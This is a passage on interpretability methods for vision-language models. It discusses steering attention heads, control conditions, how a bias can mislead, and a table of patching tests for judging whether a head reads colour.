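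On image pairs not used to compute these values, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which already scored perfectly on most of the test sets. Amplifying the same number of random heads changed accuracy by 0.1, −0.4 and −0.1 points, respectively. The choice of heads therefore matters, but the random heads were drawn from all layers, while the selected heads were mostly in the middle and late layers. Random heads from those same layers would have been a stricter control.

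The study also partly answers the questions that Hase and colleagues raise. Steering only the highest-ranked head improved Ministral by 4.2 points but InternVL by just 0.1, so a high rank did not guarantee a useful repair. In Gemma, steering a larger set of heads improved performance by 13.3 points but lowered the score on general questions by 2.5 points. The smallest set of heads whose removal destroys the behaviour is therefore not always the best set to steer to improve it.

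Even the best place to correct an error may not be where the error arises. Suppose a model chooses "left" when a score is positive and "right" when it is negative. The score is the sum of a constant bias of 2 towards "left" and visual evidence of +1 or −1 from a few heads. The model therefore always answers "left", with scores of 3 and 1. The steering rule multiplies the visual evidence by 3.75, which changes the scores to 5.75 and −1.75, so both answers are correct. Yet the heads were already working properly, and the error came from a bias that arose elsewhere. Something similar may have happened in Gemma, which strongly favoured one answer on several test sets. A bias can also inflate a gain, as the additional "yes" answers after *V-SEAM*'s rescaling showed.

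Small gains in accuracy need careful interpretation. Jiang and colleagues strengthened the heads for visual knowledge in InternVL3-8B and report that accuracy on visual knowledge questions rose from 88.54% to 91.67%. The test set had 96 of these questions, so the gain is three more correct answers.

### Testing the claim "this head reads colour"

Suppose patching one head between two versions of a car photograph changes a model's answer from "blue" to "red". A researcher who says that the head reads colour is claiming that it takes the colour from the visual tokens, does so for many objects, and passes it on to layers that use it. The researcher should choose the head with one set of images and test it with another, compare it with other heads in the same layer, and report the effect on questions the model originally got wrong and on those it got right.

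| Intervention | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the head between recoloured copies of many objects | The answer moves towards the colour in the other copy | This happens only with cars, or only with red and blue |
| Patch between images with the same colour but a different position or background | The logit difference between colours hardly changes | It changes about as much as with recoloured copies |
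| Patch between images that differ only in shape, and ask about the shape | Little effect | The head restores the shape as well |
| Stop only this head from attending to the object's visual tokens | The score for the right colour falls | Nothing changes, so the head may get the colour from text tokens |
| Show a yellow banana, and copy in the head's output from a blank image with the same question | The score for "yellow" falls | The score stays the same, so the head may supply the colour from memory |
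| Replace the head's output with its average over images of many colours | The score falls more than with other heads in the layer | It falls no more than with those heads |
| Ask whether two objects have the same colour, and swap the head's output at the word for one of them | Two runs that both gave "no" combine to give "yes" | The answer stays "no" |

Some of these results would narrow the claim without refuting it. If the head also restores shape, it may read visual properties in general. If it restores colour but doesn't need access to the object's visual tokens, it may pass on colour information from an earlier head. Path patching can test this possibility because it changes what one component receives from another while leaving its other inputs unchanged. The researcher would give the later head the earlier head's output from the recoloured image and check whether the answer still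 changes.

A weak effect after removing a head is ambiguous, because other heads may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of a language model in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. With that much compensation, a head would look less than a third as important as it is. The researcher could remove the suspected backups too. If the score for the right colour still hardly fell, the head might carry colour without the model needing it.
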